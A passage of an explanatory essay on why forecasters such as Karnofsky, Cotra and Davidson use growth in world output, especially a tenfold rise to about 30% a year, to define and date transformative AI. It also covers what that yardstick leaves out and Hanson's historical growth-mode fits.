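# World economic growth as a yardstick for transformative AI: why it was chosen and what it leaves out

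## World output, growth rates and the idea of transformative AI

Gross world product, or world output, is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists use it to measure the size of the world economy. Since about 2020, a group of researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have also used it to study when AI might change the world as much as farming or industry once did. They call this *transformative AI*, and many of them treat a very large rise in the growth rate of world output as the sign that it has arrived.

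### World output and how fast it grows

Counting only final goods and services avoids counting anything twice. A loaf of bread is counted at the price the shopper pays, which already covers the baker's flour. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains that multiplying the world's population by its average income gives the same total. The two roughly agree because whatever one person spends on a good or service becomes someone else's income. A world of 8 billion people with an average income of $12,000 has an output of $96 trillion. That output could double because the population doubled or because the same people earned twice as much. It could also double because factories made twice as many phones, shirts and everything else, or because they made the same number at twice the value. Past growth has mixed all of these.

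Prices complicate the comparison of one year with another. Suppose output rises from $100 trillion to $105 trillion while prices in general rise by 2%. Part of the increase is only higher prices. Dividing 105 by 1.02 gives about 102.9, so production itself grew by about 2.9%. *Real output* is output with the effect of general price changes removed, and it is what forecasters of AI have in mind when they write about growth. (Taking out price changes means averaging over thousands of goods, each weighted by its share of spending.)

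The *growth rate* is the increase in real output over a year divided by output at the start of that year. The usual source for world growth is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) every spring and autumn. To calculate a world figure, the IMF first has to make national statistics comparable, as Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* notes. In October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). That is ordinary by modern standards, since Davidson puts the average since 1900 at about 3%.

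Growth compounds, so differences between rates are easier to grasp as a *doubling time*, the number of years output takes to double at a given rate. If output starts at Y and grows at a rate g every year, after T years it is Y × (1 + g)^T. It has doubled when (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3% annual growth (g = 0.03), output doubles in about 23 years (0.693 / 0.0296). At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 / 0.262).

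| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.01 |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.10 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

At low growth rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years. The estimate is accurate at 3% but poor at 30%, where it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6. A tenfold increase in growth from 3% to 30% therefore shortens the doubling time by a factor of about nine rather than ten.

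Davidson, who wrote his report as a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls growth of 30% a year "explosive growth" and uses history to show how strange it would be. Electrification in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950; at ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years. He does not assume that every field would speed up equally (fundamental physics might not speed up at all) or that the result would be good for people.

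### A funder's question

The idea of transformative AI came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff choose among causes as different as malaria, housing policy and factory farming by asking how important each one is, how much money it already receives, and how much good more money would do.

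On this scheme, a problem's importance depends on how many people it affects and how deeply. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, had considered American policy reforms with his colleagues that were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For some causes, he thought it right to consider even larger effects, as he explains in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He proposed asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything that might happen in the cause at hand could compare. The answer is usually no, but when it is yes, he thought a funder would be making a mistake to ignore the possibility.

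Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He believed that AI might do this, and he did not think the idea too outlandish to consider. Two such transitions had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and both seemed to him to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, and so from applied human intelligence.

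Readers kept taking the definition of transformative AI to mean a smaller change than intended. In a later note, Open Philanthropy blamed the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which people usually use for a much smaller change. To show the scale it meant, the note includes a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars.

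### Why the forecasters needed a milestone

The funder wanted to know the timing of the change as well as its size. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that he chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, which makes that soon for a philanthropist. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have funded work on AI, but as a lower priority.

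Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher who worked on the forecast, explained how it would affect the organisation's spending in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. If there was a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, the organisation would move money towards AI and could target it quite specifically, since there was a fair chance that people already knew which institutions would build the systems, and even what designs they would use. If the plausible dates were 40 to 80 years away, it would favour slow, broad investments, such as work with high-school students. The people worth talking to would then be the parents of future AI researchers, because the researchers would not yet have been born.

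A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive needs a clearly defined event to date. "A transition comparable to the industrial revolution" is too vague, since two forecasters could name years decades apart while disagreeing only about what counts as comparable. Karnofsky said that his definition left a lot of room for judgment, and he supplied a longer version. Cotra chose a tenfold rise in the economy's growth rate. In her 2020 draft report, she estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

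Defining the milestone by growth also opened the forecast to criticism from outside AI research, because economists and AI forecasters were now talking about the same quantity. In his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson pointed out that a strong economic case for growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, for the whole century. He looked for such a case but found none he thought strong enough.

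Cotra's original forecast is now dated. In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040, and according to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most current estimates for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The term "transformative AI" is still in use. Coefficient Giving put it in the title of a $10–30 million call for proposals on global health and well-being, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised in June. Economists use it too. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, builds a research agenda around Karnofsky's definition and lists annual real growth of at least 30% among the proposed signs that such AI has arrived.

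### Concept, operational definition and proxy

Three things are easy to confuse when we use a number to represent an idea. Lead poisoning, one of the causes Coefficient Giving funds, is a good example.

The *concept* is the harm that lead does to people's bodies and minds. Everyone understands it well enough to care about it, but it does not come with a test. An *operational definition* supplies a test, such as counting a child as poisoned if a blood sample contains more than five micrograms of lead per decilitre. The threshold is partly a matter of choice, but once it is set, two laboratories should agree about the same child. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something important that they cannot measure directly or in time. Blood surveys of a whole population can take years to show the effect of a policy change, so Coefficient Giving often judges its grants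 by the amount of lead in spices or paint.

A proxy is useful as long as it changes along with what it stands for. In Bangladesh, lead in turmeric seems to have been a useful proxy for people's exposure to lead. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. If people had been getting most of their lead from old batteries, cleaner turmeric would have barely lowered those levels.

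Transformative AI is conceived as a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the tenfold rise in growth is its operational definition. Cotra also used an explicit proxy, the year in which somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that would cause this rise in growth if copies of it were at work everywhere. She expected the proxy to err in both directions. Several specialised systems might together produce the same growth sooner, and a shortage of training data might delay it after the computation had become affordable.

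World output plays two of these roles, which often causes confusion. When a forecaster stipulates that 30% growth *counts* as a transformation, output is part of an operational definition, which can be convenient or clumsy but hardly false. When someone takes fast growth as a sign that living standards or the balance of power have changed, output is a proxy. This use assumes that growth and these other changes happen together. That assumption may well be false, and someone can reject it while still accepting the definition.

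### The argument for world output

The case for using world output as the yardstick draws on several of these writers. It comes to four premises:

1. **It is neutral about mechanism.** A growth figure makes no assumption about which AI systems cause an effect or by what route. Cotra told Filan that the idea of transformative AI was meant to avoid arguments over whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether a machine could love. A single model doing the work of scientists and a swarm of dull programs running warehouses would go into the same total.
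2. **It is comparable with history.** Karnofsky's definition is a comparison with two past events, so it calls for a quantity that exists on both sides of the comparison. Economic historians have estimated output far into the past. Ten thousand years ago, on the figures Davidson uses, it took around 3,000 years to double.
3. **It can be checked.** Statistical agencies and the IMF publish growth figures for their own purposes, whatever AI forecasters may have predicted. If someone forecasts 30% growth by a certain year, other people can in principle look up whether it happened.
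4. **It moves with what people care about.** In his later *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defends gross domestic product, the national counterpart of world output, as a measure of AI's impact because it correlates with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation.

These premises are meant to show that growth in world output is a good yardstick for whether, and when, AI has become transformative. They don't amount to a proof, because each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and "good" has to mean good enough for the purpose. Open Philanthropy's purpose was to decide where to put its money and how soon.

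World population would do fairly well on the first three premises, since it can be counted whatever causes it to change, the estimates go back thousands of years, and the United Nations publishes new ones. Yet nobody proposes to use population growth to date the arrival of transformative AI. Output is preferred because of the fourth premise, the belief that when output grows ten times as fast, a great deal else that matters has changed too.

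## Defining AI by its effect on output instead of its design

Forecasters who define advanced AI by its effect on world output care how much the world changes, and they prefer not to predict what kind of machine will change it. Their definition is *mechanism-neutral*, much as a drink-driving law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood whether it came from beer or whisky.

### Definitions by ability

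Most older terms for advanced AI describe what a machine can do, usually by comparison with a person. Karnofsky discussed three of them in 2016. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Wikipedia at the time defined *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as the intelligence of a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. *High-level machine intelligence* means AI that can do the work of most professions no worse than a typical human would.

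To apply any of these tests, someone has to list the tasks and compare the machine's performance with a person's. That works badly for a machine with uneven abilities. A program that outperformed every chemist but could not manage a hotel would fail all three, yet it might change the world more than a program that did everything adequately.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that "human-level AI" and AGI are poorly defined terms that direct attention to human-like or very general systems, when less general ones could also have extreme effects on society. They also note that defining AI by its economic effects has a long history. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, expected machines to be able to take over any human function in an organisation, and in 1965 he discussed the consequences in purely economic terms.

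### Karnofsky's three routes

Karnofsky called his comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions "rough" and added a more detailed definition. On this version, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

1. AI that does science. The systems can perform every necessary function of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology. People later widely credit that technology as the main driver of a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
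2. AI that does most paid work. The systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages. They can do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
3. AI-centred technology. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

"Without human help" means that the systems could do the work alone. Human scientists might well keep working with them, and the two together might make faster progress. Karnofsky included the condition to separate such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

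The date in the description of paid work also matters. Jobs change as machines take over parts of them, so a test based on the work people do *now* would change every year. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, notes that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mostly farming. Machines would therefore have passed a test based on that work long ago. People moved into other work, and as Cotra understands the history, waves of automation have had little or no long-term effect on the share of people who are employable.

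Only the description of paid work tests ability alone. The other two mention a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, so they keep the vagueness that Karnofsky wrote the detailed version to reduce. The description of science also depends on what people "widely credit" afterwards, so nobody could apply it until well after the event. Karnofsky admitted that the detailed definition was far from precise and that neither version strictly implied the other. He hoped the detailed one would help people imagine how they might judge in the future whether transformative AI had arrived.

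He gave two reasons for casting the net so wide. A system with narrower powers than a superintelligence might bring different benefits and dangers, and these could still deserve a funder's attention. The other reason concerns probability. If every high-level machine intelligence would be transformative, and some other systems would be too, then for any year *t*

P(transformative AI by *t*) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by *t*)

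Karnofsky thought transformative AI was mostly an easier target than high-level machine intelligence, so he took a survey about the latter as support for his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In the 2014 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers by what year they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within Karnofsky's 20 years. He didn't rely on the survey heavily, because he suspected that many of the researchers had answered without much thought.

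Because the definition of transformative AI is wide, someone who learns that it has arrived knows only that it is important. They would know much more about what machines can do if they learned that high-level machine intelligence had arrived. Filan suggested to Cotra that defining AI without describing a machine might leave people unsure what they were working on. Cotra agreed that the definition lacked concreteness. She said it was useful for telling others what Open Philanthropy cared about, but that the staff used more specific scenarios when they thought about strategy.

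### From the industrial revolution to a factor of ten

Cotra's 2020 report defines transformative AI as software that "causes a tenfold acceleration" in world economic growth, provided that people use it wherever that would be profitable. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*.

She explained where the ten came from in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The term covers one system or a collection of systems with an unprecedentedly large impact, she said, while trying to be "relatively agnostic about the form that takes". To make this more definite, she compared growth on either side of the industrial revolution. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% a year after. Growth today is 2–3%, and the same proportional jump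 would take it to 20–30%:

new growth rate = growth today × (growth after ÷ growth before) = 3% × (1% ÷ 0.1%) = 30%

Cotra compares the two periods by the ratio of their growth rates, which makes more sense than subtracting one from the other because growth compounds. On her figures, the industrial revolution raised growth from 0.1% to 1% a year, which cut the doubling time of world output from about 700 years to 70. That was an increase of only 0.9 percentage points. The same increase today would bring growth to just under 4%, which few people would call a revolution.

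The choice of dates is less well supported. Davidson cites a historical series, used by his colleague David Roodman, in which growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The last increase is again tenfold, but it starts from three times Cotra's level and takes about 500 years. Combining her figures with his shows how much the threshold depends on the dates chosen.

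| Growth before | Growth after | Factor | Same factor applied to 3% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Cotra) | 1% (Cotra) | 10 | 30% |
| 0.3% (Davidson, 1400) | 3% (Davidson, after 1900) | 10 | 30% |
| 0.3% (Davidson, 1400) | 1% (Cotra) | 3.3 | 10% |
| 0.1% (Cotra) | 3% (Davidson, after 1900) | 30 | 90% |

World output would double in about seven years at 10% growth and in little more than one year at 90%. So the tenfold increase is a round number of about the right size, and 30% is not a rate historians have measured. The imprecision hardly matters for many purposes, since even 10% is more than three times the average growth rate since 1900.

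The definition also has no time limit, so taken literally it would include software that raised growth tenfold over five centuries. Cotra had something much faster in mind. She told Filan that if someone dropped a transformative model into the world of the day, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. But she was forecasting when the software would exist, and the boom could come later. Open Philanthropy makes a similar allowance in its note on the term, where it says that by 1810 the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed, although most of it was still to come.

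Other writers have defined transformative AI by different tests. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions from 2016 to 2019. One, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what would count as radical. Another, by Michael Horowitz, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but excludes superintelligence.

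Definitions have continued to vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the comparison with the industrial revolution. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* restates Karnofsky's three routes and also mentions Microsoft's threshold of $100 billion in profit. This threshold also defines AI by its economic effect, but it is far less demanding, since $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output.

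*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) returns to defining transformative AI by ability, as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. It then predicts that growth could rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing power. Cotra's definition includes the ability to cause fast growth, whereas here fast growth is a forecast that could be wrong. Two people who both expect "transformative AI by 2035" may therefore expect quite different things.

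### Design, route and cause

A yardstick can be mechanism-neutral in three ways. It can be neutral about *design*, meaning what the AI is like, such as whether it is one program or thousands, a neural network or something else. It can be neutral about *route*, meaning how the AI changes the world, whether by replacing workers, speeding up research or winning wars. It can also be neutral about *cause*, meaning whether AI was responsible at all. The table applies three definitions to five cases that distinguish these kinds of neutrality.

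| Case | Cotra's tenfold growth | Karnofsky's detailed definition | High-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general system that does most paid work and raises growth tenfold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thousands of narrow tools with the same effect on output | Yes | Yes, if together they can do most paid work | No, since no single system can |
| AI that can do only science | Only if its discoveries could raise growth tenfold | Yes, if they lead to a technology that drives a transition | No |
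| Human minds copied onto computers | Growth passes, but this may not be AI | Only if the copies count as AI | Only if the copies count as AI |
| AI useful only for weapons or surveillance | No | Yes, if it drives a transition | No |

A test based only on output takes no account of how AI is designed. One general system and many narrow tools count the same if they would produce the same output in every year.

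Cotra's change of mind shows why this definition is useful. In 2020 she gave significant weight to the idea that a transformative system would have to learn new things as efficiently as a person does. Training such a system could take far more computation because the feedback comes slowly. A naive guess is that getting a useful signal once an hour instead of once a second multiplies the computation by 3,600. In 2022 she told the Future of Life Institute that she now thought it more likely that a system could be transformative without this ability. A program could do software engineering by drawing on far more memorised knowledge than any human programmer has, and its work could speed up AI research. If transformative AI were ten years of research away, a tool that made research ten times faster would bring it within one year.

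She described this as lowering her bar for what "transformative" means, though she kept the threshold of a tenfold rise in growth and lowered her estimate of the ability a machine would need to start it. If she had defined transformative AI as a machine that learns like a person, she would have had to change the definition or keep forecasting something that no longer seemed necessary for that rise in growth.

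Her forecast was much less neutral about design than her definition. To estimate how much computation a transformative model would need, she imagined a "virtual human", a program that could do whatever a remote worker can do, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed this would be enough, and perhaps slightly more than enough, for a tenfold acceleration. She based her estimate on the brain, which, by her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, does the equivalent of about 10^15 simple calculations a second. She told Filan that she divided this by ten because the model need not match a brain in everything, then multiplied by about a hundred because human inventions tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The result was about 10^16 calculations a second, ten times the figure for the brain.

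This calculation uses no growth rate. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, also notes this in a footnote. The calculation seems to depend mainly on comparisons with biology, and Cotra would probably have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI.

This is not inconsistent. Suppose there are *n* ways of reaching transformative AI, and the first would succeed in year T₁, the second in year T₂, and so on. The year it actually arrives is the earliest of these:

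T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Transformative AI could be reached by several paths, and it arrives when the first of them succeeds. The date estimated for any one path is therefore an upper limit on the arrival date. Cotra accepted this reasoning in principle but treated her date as a median, because forecasts of this kind had tended to be too early.

In practice, fewer kinds of AI may also be able to meet the definition than it allows in principle. According to a summary of Davidson's work by Coefficient Giving, AI could drive explosive growth only if it could replace human workers in most jobs, including frontier research, starting businesses and running factories. If so, almost anything that passed the growth test would also come close to high-level machine intelligence. The thousands of narrow tools would still count, but only if together they could do nearly everything people do for a living.

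A robot that picks fruit and a program that designs a better battery both add to world output through what people buy. World output leaves out effects that never lead to a purchase.

Science is an awkward case for a definition based on output. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that analyses the literature, comes up with hypotheses and designs experiments. He imagined it speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he treated either as a candidate for "transformative". But the two revolutions had very different effects on output. On Open Philanthropy's chart of human well-being, the change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than any around the Scientific Revolution of the 17th century. An AI that made discoveries as important as Newton's every year might leave growth at 3% for a long time, until someone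 turned them into things people would pay for.

The effects of weapons and surveillance are even harder to measure by output. Statistical agencies value most government services at what they cost to provide, because nobody sells them. A system that let a government read every message its citizens sent would therefore add only its cost to output, however much power it gave the government. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons to show that a technology can be transformative in one narrow area. Most people would agree that these weapons transformed warfare and international relations, but they are not what economists call a general purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and has many uses, as electricity did.

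Cotra's definition refers to the growth a system *would* cause if people used it wherever that was profitable, so a system could be transformative even if it were never used that way. Cotra told the Future of Life Institute that developers might use a powerful system for military advantage instead of selling it, and Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which the superpowers keep most of the best AI research to themselves. But an AI that could only guide missiles or recognise faces might satisfy Karnofsky's description of AI-centred technology and still fail Cotra's test, however widely people used it.

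Cotra's numerical version of Karnofsky's idea largely leaves out one of his three routes. Her yardstick is neutral only among routes that work through the market.

A growth figure doesn't show what caused the growth, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to date the arrival of AI. Cotra pointed out that a curve fitted to past growth might be forecasting some other development, such as mind uploading, in which people would move their minds onto computers and run them much faster. Growth of 30% a year could even come from recovery after a disaster. If a catastrophe halved world output, less than three years of such growth would restore it without any new technology.

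The word "causes" in Cotra's definition excludes growth that comes from recovering after a disaster. It is less clear whether the definition covers uploaded minds, which would be software in some sense, although Cotra contrasted them with AI. Kokotajlo thinks such questions are unlikely to come up. He doubts that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could speed up the world economy in the next twenty years or so. Robots might, but he expects that this would be because of advances in AI. He therefore thinks that very fast growth in the near future would be good evidence of AI. He adds that growth is a poor predictor of AI because it is an effect of AI progress, so using past growth to forecast AI is like using the trend in global temperatures to forecast how much fossil fuel people will burn.

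### Whether computing already qualifies

When Karnofsky published a series of posts in 2021 about forecasting transformative AI, one reader replied that ordinary computing might already meet the definition. The world economy almost tripled during the industrial revolution, which by some datings lasted the 80 years from about 1760 to 1840. In the 80 years from 1940 to 2020 it grew about thirtyfold by the reader's reckoning, and on the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates it more than tripled between 1940 and 1965 alone. Since 1940 the Soviet Union has also fallen, China has risen, and the United Nations and the European Union have been founded. Software was only one cause of this growth, but the economy could not have grown so much without it. The reader suggested that existing software had therefore arguably "precipitated" a transition as large as the industrial revolution.

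The objection doesn't depend on the exact figures. At 3% a year, the average since 1900, output still grows more than tenfold in 80 years. The objection works well against the loose definition, which gives no way to compare two transitions.

This objection has much less force against Cotra's definition. Output can grow thirtyfold in 80 years without any acceleration, at a steady rate of about 4.3% a year. In the series Davidson cites, growth had already passed 3% shortly after 1900, decades before there were electronic computers. Computing therefore did not multiply the growth rate by ten. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also note that many historians see the industrial revolution as the beginning of a self-sustaining growth that has continued to the present. If those historians are right, some of the growth since 1940 is a result of the industrial revolution and can't be counted as the effect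 of a rival to it.

The reader also objected to the growth definition itself. Suppose growth rose tenfold while software made up no larger a share of the economy than it does now. Software would be essential to the boom, but other things might be just as essential. The reader asked whether the software would then count as transformative.

In an invented example, the world economy grows at 3% a year with neither advanced AI nor cheap robot bodies. With only the robot bodies, growth stays at 3%, because nothing is clever enough to run them. With only the AI it is 6%, and with both it is 30%. Starting from both, removing the AI would lower growth by 27 percentage points, and removing the robots would lower it by 24. These effects add up to 51 points, but the two inventions together raised growth by only 27. There is no correct way to divide the credit, because most of the increase came from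 having both.

Cotra's thought experiment of dropping a model into the world of the day settles some of these cases. Whether a program counts as transformative then depends on what else has been invented. In the example, the AI is transformative if it arrives after the robots, because growth then rises from 3% to 30%. If it arrives before them, growth only doubles, and the AI is not yet transformative.

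Whether AI meets the definition also depends on whether one judges each program separately. If ten generations of AI each raised growth by 26%, growth would end up ten times as high, and no single generation would have come near the threshold. Cotra allowed for a collection of systems, which helps, but someone still has to decide how far back the collection goes, for example whether it includes software from 2020.

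The reader's more serious worry was about slow change. If output grew 1% a year for 150 years, it would multiply by only about four and a half. Yet by then AI might have changed people's values, or locked one set of values in place, as thoroughly as it would have in a boom. Judged by growth alone, such a future would not count as transformative.

Karnofsky conceded that "transformative AI" was quite vague and that he could not simply hand it to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. He still thought the term referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He liked the definition in Cotra's report, which had a footnote acknowledging that AI could be transformative without making growth behave exactly as described. The reader was not satisfied, and questioned why anyone would try to forecast the year in which transformative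 AI would arrive if the idea was too vague for a forecast that anyone could score.

For a funder in 2021, Karnofsky's answer seems good enough. Cotra told Filan that her model's estimate of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and with that much uncertainty, it makes little difference whether the threshold is 10% growth or 90%. The reader's question matters more as forecasts get closer together. Kokotajlo suggests that new AI abilities might take several years to show up in world output, since companies have to design products, test them and build factories. Two forecasters whose dates are only a few years apart may therefore agree about when AI will gain those abilities but disagree about whether to date transformative AI from then or from when output rises.

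## World output as a link to past economic transformations

Estimates of world output go back to the Stone Age, so they cover the agricultural and industrial revolutions as well as the present. Forecasters can use this record to form a *prior*, an estimate of how likely an event is before considering specific evidence for it, such as recent progress in AI.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the distinction between inside and outside views, which he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Someone who takes an inside view of growth this century looks at the details. Even on the United Nations' high projection, population growth will fall from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and poor countries slow down as they catch up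 with rich ones. These trends suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less. Someone who takes an outside view looks instead at how often growth has changed before, and by how much.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of another transition from history is to count past ones, but the result depends heavily on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Two transitions in 12,000 years implies a chance of about 2% per century. In the series Roodman uses, output rose over that time from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars), which is about 15.5 doublings. If a transition is equally likely during every doubling, a century of 3% growth, which contains 4.3 doublings, has about a 40% chance of including at least one. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both are based on only two events. Researchers have tried to do better by fitting a formula to the whole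 series.

### Estimating output before there were statistics

For most of the period, output is population multiplied by income per person. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as the income needed for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so changes in output before then mostly reflect changes in population.

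Scholars have reconstructed early populations from Chinese and Roman censuses and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Most draw on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes their defence of their figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because scholars have borrowed from one another. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for every estimate before 1500.

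The income figures are weaker still. Maddison estimated world income for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. In 1998 Brad DeLong extended the series back to one million BC. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, population had grown faster when income was higher, and DeLong used this relationship to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. His method shows income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling from $467 to $453.

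Roodman dropped DeLong's method and assumed that, between Maddison's early dates, income rises and falls with population. As a result, income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. Much of the early record is therefore derived from theories of how population and income are related, and anyone who fits a formula to it is partly fitting those theories.

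### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson was the first to fit a formula to output, rather than population, over such a long period. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes history as a succession of *growth modes*, long periods in which output grows at a roughly steady rate. Hanson took DeLong's series, replaced its oldest population figures with newer ones and extended it back to two million BC, for a total of 54 data points. The newer figures may be no better than the old ones. Roodman found that one of them, a population of half a million, seems to come from an arithmetic error, since the stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million.

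Hanson first described output as a sum of exponentials. Each term grows at its own steady rate from the beginning, and the fast ones start so small that they make no visible difference until they overtake the slow ones. The best fit had four terms. Three of them matched hunting, farming and industry, but the other had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore tried blending an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with a formula that can make the change sudden or gradual:

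C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When *a* is very large, C is nearly equal to the larger of the two, so the switch is abrupt. As *a* gets closer to 0, the switch takes longer. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. He explains this by saying that the two competed for the same land and labour. His estimate for the change from farming to industry was 0.094. These two helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

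| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Doubling time in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years (dominant from 4700 BC) | 909 years (from 4856 BC) |
| No clear meaning | 58 years (from 1730) | |
| Industry | 15 years (from 1903) | 6.3 years (from 2020) |

The hunting figure can be checked against population estimates. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that the number of hunter-gatherers rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million in roughly 2 million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 250,000 years.

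In the blend, farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting had, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson supposed that the next mode would bring a similar speed-up. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144 gives 2.3 weeks for the next mode, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

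That result depends on choosing the blend, which fits the data hardly better than the sum, with an average error of 1.7% against 1.8%. With the sum, past speed-ups imply a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, well short of Cotra's 30%. The choice also affects the figures Hanson gave general readers. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he wrote that an economy doubling about every 15 years would speed up by 60 to 250 times and soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the blend's doubling time of 6.3 years.

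Hanson was less confident about when the next growth mode would arrive than about how fast it would grow. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave him dates between 2067 and 2120. When he refitted the blend using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry would become dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060.

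The year 2020 has since passed, which allows another check. When the new mode draws level with the old one, growth in the blend is the average of their two rates, or between 5% and 6% a year. The IMF forecasts 3.1% for 2026. The comparison is not exact, because DeLong added an allowance for better and more varied goods of about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800, but this accounts for only part of the difference.

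### Hyperbolic growth and its end date

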